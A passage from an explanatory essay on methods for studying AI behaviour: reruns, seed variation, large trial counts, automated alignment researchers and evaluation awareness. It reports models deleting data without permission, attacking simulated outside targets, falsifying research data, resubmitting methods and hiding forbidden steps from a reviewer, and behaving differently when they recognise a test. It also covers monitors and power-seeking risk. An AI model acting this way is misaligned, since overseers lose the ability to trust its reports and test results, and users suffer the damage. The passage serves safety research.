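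The fix weakens one of Worden's arguments, that the output of many networks is not a reproducible function of the input. However, a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may still give a very different answer if one word of the prompt changes.

### Changing one thing at a time

AI researchers can rerun a model from the same point with one thing changed, so any difference beyond chance must come from that change. Drug trials compare groups of different people because doctors cannot test a drug and a placebo on the same patient at the same time.

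OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes replaying 54,218 coding tasks from the company's internal use, with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each producing the final turn. An AI monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission, in 34 of Astra's turns and 73 of Sol's. Both models had the same tasks, so easier tasks cannot explain Astra's lower count.

AISI kept the model the same and changed its instructions. It put Astra in simulated cybersecurity tests where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. Astra attacked simulated outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled out using it. The wording therefore had a large effect in this setting.

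Researchers can rerun the network exactly, but not its environment. In OpenAI's comparison, another AI system had to invent the responses of the programs the agents used. A judge model was then shown each original conversation with its replay and asked to identify the original. It mistook Astra's replay for the original 42.6 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected for a perfect imitation.

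### Training the same model ten times

Researchers can repeat both a network's answers and its training. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the training text, so the same training procedure produces a different network when the seed changes.

The research group EleutherAI published Pythia, a set of ten language models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. For each model it released 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training). *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained the five smallest sizes nine more times each, for a total of 50 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints.

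Average scores on multiple-choice tests hardly depended on the seed. Only two of the 50 runs were outliers, and in both the loss had jumped suddenly during training. Models of every size also began to answer better than chance at about the same point, after about 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

Individual answers varied more. The researchers measured agreement between models that differed only in their seed with Cohen's kappa:

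κ = (share of matching answers − share expected by chance) ÷ (1 − share expected by chance)

By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. If each question has four options and chance agreement is 25 percent, two models give the same answer to about 62.5 percent of the questions and different answers to the rest, even though their overall scores are nearly the same.

Two models that had learned the same half of the answers and picked the rest at random would also agree on 62.5 percent, so this level of agreement doesn't show that the models had learned different things. The models were small and scored no better than chance on the hardest tests, so larger ones might agree more.

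Scores for gender bias varied widely between seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests were unreliable and that the models' actual biases differed less. Repeated training cannot show how much a disposition varies if the test for it is unreliable. The study did not measure dispositions such as deception.

For larger models, the Allen Institute for AI has released the weights, data, code and checkpoints of its OLMo series, which includes a model with 32 billion weights. Another group trained a 7-billion-weight model with ten random seeds but did not publish the checkpoints.

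### Thousands of trials and automated researchers

Trials of a finished model are cheap. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, examined a near-final version of Astra over three days. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17 percent. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do, so its rate in those conditions is probably below 0.015 percent, by the rule of three. A drug trial would need many thousands of patients to detect such a difference.

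Being able to run many trials does not remove the need for separable parts. Even at 10,000 trials a day, testing all 850 billion combinations in the earlier 25-parameter example would take about 230,000 years.

Experiments that involve training take more work, because someone has to think of a method, program it and check the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave this work to AI agents for ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and giving in to disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent the model to a separate program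 for scoring. The agents could read one another's results but not the test questions.

The score for each test was

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) ÷ (1 − old score)

A model that improves from 60 to 80 percent closes half the gap to 100 percent. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each of three to five tests. This mean is zero if any share is zero, so a method had to improve the model on every test. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

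For all ten failures, the agents' best method also improved the model on a further test that the agents knew nothing about. When agents trained against only one test, the improvement did not generalise. These results support using several different tests. The selected methods also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, though this is a short extrapolation.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a person $150. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. The highest of many noisy scores overstates how good that method is. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had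 a typical random error of 2 points, the highest-scoring one would appear about 5 points better than it was.

In a smaller study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had received only part of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, it raised the model's score on an automated alignment audit to 65 percent, close to the released version's 72 percent. The audit covered only the ten failures that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

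A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts in the main study. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to get a better score by luck, but some agents tried to hide a forbidden step from the reviewer. The true number may be higher, partly because the model that confirmed the cases was also Claude Opus 4.8.

The agents also need a test to work towards. Chen and colleagues warn that no test exists for failures nobody has seen yet, and that failures which appear only after days of work would require much slower experiments. So far, automation mainly speeds up research on conditions people already know how to test.

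### Tests that a model can recognise

Plutonium ages the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it, but a language model may behave differently if it detects that it is being tested. Researchers call this detection evaluation awareness.

In September 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that evaluation awareness rose during an experimental run that was part of the training of OpenAI's model o3. The run used reinforcement learning to improve the model's abilities before any safety training. Early in the run, the model's written reasoning mentioned that it might be in an alignment test in 2 percent of the tests. Late in the run, it did so in 20.6 percent. OpenAI noted in March 2026 that the run had not trained the model on alignment tests, so the rise did not come from practice on them.

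Reruns show that a model's reasoning about being tested affects its behaviour. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about Apollo's work, Hobbhahn (2025) reports that covert misbehaviour became more common when researchers removed test-aware passages from a model's reasoning, and rarer when they inserted such passages. Anthropic got a similar result by changing activations inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 to weaken some features associated with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less and misbehaved more.

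In another experiment, OpenAI told the model that it was in a test and that a high score would prevent its release. In a second version, OpenAI told it that a low score would prevent its release. Signs of evaluation awareness increased during training only in the first version, which gave the model a reason to underperform. Both versions mentioned a test, so the incentive must have made the difference.

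Evaluation awareness does not always lead to good behaviour, and a model that seems unaware of a test may have noticed it. In a test of whether OpenAI's o3 would falsify a log, the share of runs in which the model reasoned about scoring or oversight fell from 55 percent late in training to 3 percent at release. Misbehaviour fell from 95 percent to below 1 percent over the same period. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model now behaved well for the right reasons or had only stopped writing such reasoning down.

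Newer models also show evaluation awareness. In the replayed coding tasks, Astra's reasoning showed it 9.6 percent of the time and Sol's 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original conversations, which came from several models. On the tasks where neither model showed it, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer serious flags than Sol. This suggests that the awareness models write down doesn't explain the difference, but the check can't rule out an effect from awareness they don't write down.

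*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models whether transcripts came from tests or real use. It scored each model by how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three companies did better than that company's older ones. The scores measure how well models can recognise tests when asked, provided they answer honestly, but not how often they consider the question unprompted.

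Drug trials avoid a similar problem by not telling patients whether they are taking the drug or a placebo. AI testers try to make their tests look like real use, but models are getting better at telling the difference. Suppose a model behaves well in all 10,000 trials, but it recognises 9,000 of them as tests and would behave well in any trial it recognised. Only the other 1,000 trials are evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.3 percent on its failure rate in those conditions, rather than 0.03 percent. Testers cannot make this correction unless they know which trials the model recognised.

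### Closed weights and single runs

Most leading AI companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so outside researchers can send prompts but cannot read or change activations. Li and colleagues think examining activations would be a valuable check on their method because it does not require asking the model anything, but they cannot do this for closed models.

Even the companies seldom train a frontier model twice. The largest PolyPythias models had 410 million weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens. The imaginary model in the scaling-law example, with 700 billion weights and 14 trillion tokens, would need about 80,000 times as much computation. Researchers can therefore measure how behaviour varies between seeds in small models, but must extrapolate to large ones.

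Simulations of dangerous situations are also hard to interpret. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked outside targets only because it had identified them as simulated, the tests are much weaker evidence of what it would do on the real internet. But AISI also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting.

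Reruns cannot include the real opportunities to take power that an AI would have in the critical regime. Researchers can restore a network to its earlier state after a failed test, but they could not restore the world if an AI had used such an opportunity.
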